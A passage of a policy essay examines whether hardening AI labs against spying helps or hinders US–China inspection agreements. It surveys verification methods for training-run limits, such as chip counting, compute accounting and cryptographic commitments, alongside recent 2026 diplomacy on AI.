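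Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state that can do this has "leverage to demand transparency measures", including inspection. The inspected state gains too, because it can show that a data centre is only serving customers and so give its rival less reason to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, but the comparison is loose. Members of that treaty opened their territory without anyone threatening to bomb what stayed closed, and Moscow did not agree until its government had changed.

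Iraq is a closer precedent. It readmitted inspectors in November 2002, when the United States was openly preparing to invade. The threat got the inspectors in, but their findings did not persuade the United States not to invade. Iraq was also far weaker than the United States, whereas China and the United States can each hurt the other badly, and neither has much experience of admitting inspectors under threat.

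Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in a later essay, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, that states will not rush to build verification "without a strong cause", and that mutual deterrence could supply one. The first claim fits the history well. The United States set up its inspection agency in January 1988, the month after Reagan signed a treaty that needed one. It is harder to say whether sabotage would give governments that cause.

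These essays come close to arguing against the idea that hardened labs lead to inspection, because the deterrence they describe works only while rivals can still find out about AI projects and damage them. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to protect their weights from terrorists and criminals, but they count on governments being able to get in, and remark that an unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone is enough to spy on most companies. Their scheme needs roughly RAND's security level 3, which stops criminals but not states.

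They even suggest that governments agree not to fortify their AI projects, as the superpowers did in 1972 when they limited their missile defences and stayed vulnerable to each other. Hendrycks and Khoja go further, saying that if a state hardened its projects while refusing to negotiate or be transparent, they would take this as confirmation of "belligerent intentions". American officials drew the same conclusion from Saddam's closed palaces, and they were mostly wrong about what was inside. A company has ordinary reasons for tight security, such as stopping competitors and criminals from stealing a product worth billions.

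A lab can also be secure against spies without being secure against attack. A company could keep foreign intelligence services from ever reading its model weights but still house its chips in a large warehouse that a missile could destroy. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building the warehouse underground would take three to five times as long as building it above ground, and doing so could push the cost of a project into the hundreds of billions of dollars. A hardened lab would therefore probably keep out covert attacks but remain vulnerable to the crudest ones, such as a missile strike. The rival would keep some leverage, but could use it only by threatening something close to war.

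A better argument for hardening, which does not depend on threats, is that good security could make the risk of having inspectors easier to accept, though it would not give a government any reason to want them. A company that knows exactly who and what enters its buildings can decide what an inspector sees. In a poorly secured laboratory, a visitor might plug in a device or befriend an engineer without the host ever knowing. UNSCOM's leaders in Iraq apparently did not know what American technicians had hidden in UNSCOM's own radio masts. The Soviet managers at Votkinsk, by contrast, could accept a permanent American post because they controlled the fence and the Americans stayed outside it.

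### The leader's reason to refuse

Whether a government with secret AI work agrees to inspection depends partly on how long it expects to stay ahead. Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China would declare their largest training runs in advance and let each other check the declarations, without limiting what either could build. This would appeal to both governments if each expected to be surprised now and then, but not to one that expected its lead to last, because the advance notice would help its rival catch up or strike back in time.

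Eisenhower's advisers fit the first description. The Quantico panel recommended inspection in 1955 while it feared that the United States could soon lose its military lead. So a leading country can want inspection when it fears for its position. If American officials believe Sacks's figure of six to nine months, they are in a similar situation.

Leading AI companies hope to automate their own research by having AI systems design better ones. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as writing that this could turn a temporary lead into "a durable advantage". A government that believed this, as some may, would consider a six-month lead enough and would have little reason to let a rival inspect its labs.

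Securing AI labs against spying makes the leading country more likely to refuse inspection. While Chinese intelligence can steal American models, no American lead is secure, so Washington might as well give China some access in exchange for some warning of Chinese advances. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, think China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to, which would keep it competitive even if its own industry fell behind. Once the model weights are safe from theft, the lead is worth more, and the United States has more to lose by sharing information about it.

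Some contributors to online forums on AI safety suggest that spies may already provide good enough verification for governments to do without inspectors. Others say that companies whose secrets have already leaked can accept inspection more easily, because they have less to protect from inspectors. On either view, better security could make agreement harder.

The second suggestion is stronger. Spies can reassure their own government, but that government cannot easily show others what it knows, as the United States found when it accused Russia over the 9M729 missile and would not publish the evidence. The accused side cannot tell how much the spies have seen, so it cannot rely on them to clear its name. Spying on an AI lab is also more dangerous to the victim than photographing a missile silo. A hacker who gets far enough into a lab to test a model may be close to copying it, whereas a satellite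 could count Soviet missiles but not steal them. Governments therefore have much less reason to tolerate this kind of spying than the satellite photography they came to accept.

Some forum writers argue instead that early security would help an agreement, because a government with a safe lead could safely slow down and would have something to offer in negotiations. That is possible if the government wants to slow down, but one that wanted to win would use the same safety to keep going.

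### More wanted and more costly

Coe and Vaynman explain why arms control is rare by pointing to a trade-off between transparency and security. The same trade-off shows how hardening labs against spying could push governments either towards inspection or away from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China and the United States agree to limit the size of training runs, and that a 40 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. While American labs leak, spies and satellites together give China a 25 per cent chance of detecting a violation. Each American data centre open to Chinese inspectors adds 5 percentage points, so China needs access to three.

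China also learns something worth 1 unit of advantage from each data centre opened to it. The agreement is worth 7 units to China, so the United States can open up to seven data centres before China would do better by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement.

Now suppose the laboratories become so secure that China's spies learn nothing. Satellites alone provide a 10 per cent chance, and China needs access to six data centres. But its inspectors might pick up secrets that it can no longer steal, so each visit is worth 2 units, and the United States can open only three data centres.

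| American laboratories | Data centres China needs to see | Data centres the United States can open | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky, and spies and satellites alone give a 40 per cent chance | 0 | 7 | Yes, without inspectors |
| Leaky, and spies and satellites give a 25 per cent chance | 3 | 7 | Yes |
| Hardened | 6 | 3 | No |
| Hardened, with half of what a visitor could learn shielded | 6 | 7 | Yes |

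In the third row, China wants inspection more than before but is less likely to get it. In the last row, the company uses its control over the building to protect its secrets during a visit, so a deal becomes possible again. Hardening therefore helps only if inspectors can check one thing without learning others.

Daley describes how the same problem can get worse over time. A government that fears spying gives its rival less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's country use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the first government's fear of spying. AI can speed this up, because software that helps a monitor find a forbidden training run in a laboratory's records can also reveal other information, such as how often the laboratory runs experiments.

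### What a blinded government might do instead

Inspection would compete with at least three other responses, and a government could choose any of them without its rival's consent.

A government that can no longer spy on a lab could try harder to do so. The United States did this in the 1950s, and laboratories are already preparing for it. If hackers can't get in from outside, an intelligence service can place an employee in the lab, pressure an existing one, or tamper with a part before it is delivered. Arnold cites a report by the firm Gladstone AI on how an attacker could work out the design of a small model from the power its hardware uses. Improved AI will also help attackers, as the break-in at OpenAI suggests, though defenders can use the same tools.

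A commenter under Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggested that stealing a rival's model is arguably a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. It may also be the least violent form, since a government that has copied its rival's best model has less reason to bomb the building where it was made. A lab that makes theft impossible therefore removes one of the milder ways for a frightened rival to catch up.

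A government that cannot see how far its rival has got could also race, assuming the worst and spending accordingly. Americans who feared a missile gap wanted to do this until satellite photographs ended the scare in 1961. Photographs of AI data centres may instead increase fear, because they show the buildings growing while outsiders cannot see how good the models inside are. Racing seems the most likely response, since it requires neither proof nor agreement and both countries are already doing it.

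Sabotage is the most dangerous option, mainly because a government that can't see inside a rival's labs could misjudge their progress. Arnold, in AI Frontiers, gives the example of American analysts who notice that China is stockpiling advanced chips. They conclude that China is close to superintelligence, and Washington attacks, but China was really preparing a national cloud computing service. Analysts could also make the opposite mistake and miss a real breakthrough because it came from a new design rather than a new building. If each side thinks the other might attack on a mistaken guess, each has a reason to attack first.

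Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not governments adopted their ideas, and that inspection and agreed warnings are meant to improve visibility. They also expect the most worrying stage, when AI systems do research without people, to last months or years before it produces superintelligence, which would leave time to react. This answers only part of the objection, because under a policy of sabotaging threatening projects, governments would act on what they can see. Each mistake would therefore do more harm, and hardening labs against spying would make mistakes more common.

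Arnold's proposals conflict. Within ten days in August 2025, he published one article calling for American laboratories to become as secure as military sites and another warning that the United States and China would not be able to observe each other well enough. An American can hold both views, since the United States would benefit from hiding its own work while seeing China's. If Beijing reasons the same way, both countries will hide their work.

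Fear of the consequences might deter sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China would attack an American data centre, because the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike would be worse. In the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme but did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. If leaders judge sabotage too risky, threatening it will not get inspectors into a laboratory.

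Wildeford and Delaney write that, instead of giving in to such threats, the United States could harden its laboratories, promise massive retaliation for any attack, and deliberately make it hard for China to judge how far American AI had advanced. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a standoff without clear rules. A government that chose this strategy would be relying on secrecy, so it would have a strong reason to turn inspectors away.

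## Could AI projects be inspected without giving away their secrets?

An AI company could accept inspectors more easily if the inspectors learned only whether it was complying. How much more they would need to learn depends on what they have to check. In the agreement between the United States and China that Daley imagines, each country would declare in advance every training run that uses more than a set amount of computation on specified kinds of chip. A run above that size would break the agreement if its owner had not declared it or did not let the other side monitor it.

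National law would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large data centres to keep records of chip use that nobody could alter without leaving a trace. A secretariat run by both governments would receive a narrow set of these records and compare them with lists of chips and other evidence. If the secretariat found a discrepancy, it could ask for a visit. The governments would agree beforehand what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. Other countries that host chips would also have to cooperate, because otherwise a company could train its model abroad.

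The secretariat would need to know where the chips are, how they are connected, what they have computed, and whether either country has undeclared chips. Checking each of these would also reveal other information to a rival.

### Counting chips and tracing cables

Inspectors could start counting chips at once. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that they visit each declared data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure nobody removes any. Inspectors could also check roughly where a chip is without visiting it. Servers around the world would send the chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds cannot be more than about 300 kilometres from the server. The chip would sign its replies with a secret key, but anyone who extracted that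 key could fake them from somewhere else.

A count of chips shows how much computing power a country could mobilise in an emergency. Daley adds that it could show where the bottlenecks are and which buildings are used for national security work. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, therefore advises governments to keep AI data centres away from advanced military equipment, so that future inspectors have less to see.

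The cables matter because training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange large amounts of data throughout the run, whereas chips that answer customers' questions can work in small groups. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry text to customers, but not the data that a large training run needs. Inspectors could check the connections without seeing any code, and the setup would require only minor changes to existing equipment.

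This would let a company show that some of its data centres were not training large models. It would not work at the sites where the company did its declared training, and a competitor could learn from the layout of the cables there how the company organises its work.

### What did the chips compute?

Without special tools, an inspector standing beside a computer can learn "essentially nothing" about what it is computing, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's report. Power use gives a rough idea of how hard the chips are working, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could use it to tell a training run from other work if the operator was trying to deceive them.

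One proposed method, called compute accounting, requires a data centre to show that other work left its chips too little time to train a large model. Suppose a training run above the threshold takes 50 million chip-hours, a chip-hour being one hour's work by one chip. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If its owner can account for 176 million, only 40 million are left, which is too few for a secret run of that size.

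The owner could lie about the 176 million chip-hours in its records, so the secretariat would repeat a sample of the work and compare the results. To free enough time for a secret run, the owner would have to falsify at least 10 million chip-hours, or nearly 6 per cent of the total. If the records described 100,000 short pieces of work and the secretariat repeated 50 at random, it would have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one with a false record. About 40 chips could repeat those 50 pieces in 90 days. In the nuclear test ban talks, by contrast, even 20 visits a year would have left a good chance of missing a test.

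The calculation assumes that every false record fails when the secretariat repeats the work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, list this as an unsolved problem, because an operator might design code and data to pass the test. The owner could also split a secret run between sites. Two data centres with 40 million spare chip-hours each would together have more than enough for the run, so the secretariat would have to add up the spare time across the whole country. Harack and colleagues assume that companies will be able to train models across several sites with little loss of efficiency, which would bring small data centres into the agreement as well as large ones.

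Repeating the work also requires the company's code and data, which are what it most wants to protect.

### Covering the secrets, or measuring them in a closed box

Daley's secretariat would conduct its visits under managed access, rules that let the host protect secrets unrelated to compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 sets out such rules in detail. Before inspectors enter a building, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off its computers. It may limit chemical tests to checking whether banned substances are present. Inspectors may choose at random which rooms to enter, and the host must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that anything it has covered is not a violation.

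These rules suit a chemical plant, where the computers are usually irrelevant to the inspection. In an AI laboratory, a host that logged off the computers would be hiding what the inspectors had come to check.

Nuclear weapons experts faced a similar problem with warheads. The radiation from a warhead can confirm that it is real, but a detailed measurement also reveals how it is built. From the 1990s, American, Russian and international experts worked on instruments with an "information barrier". A detector measures the radiation inside a closed box, and a simple processor checks whether, for example, the object contains more than an agreed amount of weapons-grade plutonium. The inspector sees only a green or a red light. The X-ray machine at Votkinsk protected Soviet secrets more crudely, by scanning only enough of a missile to measure one stage.

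The inspector has to be sure that the host has not rigged the light to show green, and the host has to be sure that the box does not secretly store the measurement. One solution is to build several identical instruments and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take apart. No treaty has yet used such an instrument to check a warhead.

Harack and colleagues propose something similar for computation:

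1. While the chips work, they or a device on the network cables convert the data into short codes, called cryptographic commitments. A code does not reveal the data, but if anyone changes the data, it no longer matches the code.
2. The company hands over the codes and keeps the data.
3. Later the company sends the data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both governments have built and inspected.
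4. Computers there check that the data match the codes and then run the agreed tests on them. The inspecting government can keep some of its tests secret, so that the company cannot prepare for them.
5. Only the result leaves the building.

A company could use this method to show that a run stayed below the threshold without revealing its model, code or training data. But both governments would have to trust the machines, as they would have to trust the box with the light. That trust is harder to establish with advanced AI chips, because nobody can check the whole structure of a finished chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues would therefore put the checking functions into separate devices. These can use older, simpler chips, which the two countries might even manufacture together. The neutral data centre would also handle secrets from both countries' laboratories, so every capable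 intelligence service would want to break into it.

Some of the technology is already on sale. Confidential computing, a feature of recent Nvidia chips, lets two parties run a program they have both approved on data that neither can see. OpenMined, a non-profit, has worked with Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute to try out an approach to checking AI systems. An article in Lawfare argues that companies could use this approach at scale today. That is probably true if the regulator is friendly. But Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-funded government, and in Daley's case the company's own government might be trying to cheat.

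### Sites that nobody has declared

All these methods apply to chips the secretariat knows about. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden chips as a separate task, because even perfect records from declared data centres would not reveal a secret one.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ways to monitor AI projects from outside. Satellites with infrared cameras can detect the heat from a large data centre. Analysts can use a site's electricity consumption to estimate roughly how much computation it could do, and they can search customs and bank records for large chip purchases. Each method has a workaround. A government could build underground and pump the heat into a lake, put the data centre inside a power station, or buy chips through shell companies.

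Scher and Thiergart trust satellites less than Hendrycks and his co-authors do. They would rather track chips, because few companies can make advanced ones and several small sites can do the work of one large one. They are probably right where an agreement is in force, because a government that planned to cheat would avoid building anything conspicuous.

China's own chip industry makes the chips harder to track. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that Chinese companies were ordering few of the American chips they were still allowed to buy because China was trying to make its own. He thought China was probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). American customs records do not cover chips that never leave China. Inspectors would have to count them at the factory, where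 they would also learn how many good chips it produced, a figure American officials would like to know.

People who work at a hidden site might reveal it. Baker and colleagues suggest regular interviews with staff and programmes that let them report violations in confidence. But a government could stop its citizens from contacting the secretariat, and an engineer in an interview might also give away many secrets unrelated to violations.

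### What could start now, and what would take years

| Method | How soon it could be ready | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to count chips and install cameras | At once | Scher and Thiergart |
| Confidential reporting by staff, and interviews | With little preparation | Baker and colleagues |
| Confidential computing on chips that already have it | Now, for less sensitive work | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |
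| Separate checking devices for existing data centres | Possibly several months of concentrated work | Harack and colleagues |
| A secure processor fitted to each existing chip | Under two years to design and test, then time to install | Scher and Thiergart |
| New checking features inside AI chips | Several years | Harack and colleagues |

The methods that are ready can show how many chips a site has, but mostly not what the chips have computed. Harack and colleagues conclude that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computation today, but that governments could after five years of serious effort, perhaps sooner. Scher and Thiergart likewise find that the vast majority of the methods they examined need years of research. They think more physical access could often make up for missing technology, though that would put more inspectors inside the buildings, which the technology is meant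 to avoid.

Baker and colleagues describe six separate sources of evidence: features inside the chips, devices that read network traffic, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and ordinary spying. A cheating government would have to defeat every source in use. But until researchers solve the problems that the paper lists, a determined state could probably get round the first three, which are technical. The other three depend on people, and whistleblowers and interviews need the host government to let its staff talk.

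In July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Even if work on these tools began immediately and took only two or three years, that would be a long time in AI.

### How doubt and secrecy feed each other

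Routine records could start the feedback loop that Daley describes, in which fear of spying leads to doubt and then to demands for more access. If Chinese data centres sent the secretariat daily totals of their chip use, American analysts might work out how often a laboratory's chips broke down. By comparing the totals with satellite pictures, job advertisements and published research, they might also guess when the next model was due. Beijing could not get the figures back, so it would also have to consider what better AI systems could extract from them years later.

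Beijing might therefore send monthly totals instead. An American senator who disliked the agreement could then point out that a short training run might not be noticeable in a monthly total, and demand daily totals and more visits before voting for it. Beijing would see this as proof that the Americans wanted to learn more than whether China was complying, and would offer less.

Opponents of a nuclear test ban used a sound theory, that a tester could muffle an explosion in a huge cavity, but assumed that every practical difficulty could be overcome. Daley expects the same kind of argument over AI. Opponents would ask how small a secret run the secretariat could detect, with what probability and how quickly, and they could always describe one that it would miss.

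Daley's main remedy is a property he calls "filterability". A technical body would work out everything each monitoring method could reveal besides compliance, including through repeated questions or when the answers are combined with other data. The agreement would limit how long the secretariat kept its records, and the inspected country could check what the secretariat had collected and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks. Daley admits that nobody has shown this would work for a whole agreement against a hostile state, and it would not restrict what intelligence agencies learned in other ways.

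He also wants experts to test claims about cheating before politicians argue over them. The experts would agree in advance on what kind of cheat to imagine, disclose who paid for the work and publish how uncertain the results were. A panel that both sides trusted would run the most sensitive tests in private, to avoid publishing instructions for evading the agreement. The panel's findings would not settle a dispute if either government distrusted it.

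Daley cites as a precedent the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades testing methods later used in the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The group's work shows that scientists can agree on what instruments can do before governments agree on a treaty. AI researchers would have to work much faster, and Daley suggests they start with unofficial exercises in short cycles.

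The secretariat would also have to detect violations quickly. If it discovered a secret training run only after the owner had copied the finished model, the other government would learn of the cheating too late to do anything about the model. Daley therefore wants monitoring during the run, fast visits when something looks wrong, and penalties that increase in steps, perhaps starting with extra inspections. These measures give the rival more access, which works against his first remedy. He acknowledges that his measures would only slow the loop.

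### Why a limit on computation goes out of date

Computation is useful to monitor because a large training run needs many chips and a lot of power, and it leaves evidence before the model is finished. But governments care about what a model can do, and developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. In the example above, a run over the threshold took 50 million chip-hours. If better methods halve that, a company could train an equally capable model with 25 million and would not have to declare it. The 40 million spare chip-hours, which had seemed too few to matter, would then be enough to train it in secret.

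If the governments lowered the threshold to 25 million chip-hours, the data centre would have to account for more than 191 million of its 216 million, up from 166 million. The agreement would also cover smaller companies and more ordinary commercial work. With each reduction, inspectors would therefore have to see more, and could learn more that had nothing to do with the agreement.

An agreement that also covered the abilities models gain by running longer on each answer would require monitoring chips while they serve customers. Baker and colleagues point out that even perfect verification can show only that a company followed the technical rule. Someone else has to assess whether the rule still improves safety.

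### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the American and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred name, while the Chinese government called it AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit produced no formal AI agreement. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new safeguards because he wanted the United States to keep its lead.

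Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to share good practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

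Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) that Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety. The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved". According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how this would work in practice.

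Neither government has announced any verification for these agreements. The incident channel can work without it, since each side decides what to report, much as European governments once gave notice of manoeuvres. But a government could keep quiet about an embarrassing accident, and the other would have no right to investigate. The promise on military AI would be very hard to verify even if both governments wanted to. An inspector examining a drone could not tell whether an officer would approve its next attack or whether someone would change its software the following day. Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI weapons as the least verifiable kind of agreement they studied, and expect only limited verification even after five years of work.

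Daley's agreement would be easier to check, and Chinese and Western researchers have begun to discuss verification together. On 24 November the Safe AI Forum, which organises international meetings on AI safety, published a paper by authors from both sides, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They draw on past cooperation between countries and ask how to turn broad aims into specific claims that someone can check. They discuss three approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and say that some methods are much further along than others.

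As a next step, they propose that officials and companies take part in research on verification tools both countries can trust. The private seismic stations near Semipalatinsk are a Cold War precedent for starting with research, since they came two years before the governments measured explosions at each other's test sites. But the scientists at the stations could do only what the Soviet government allowed.
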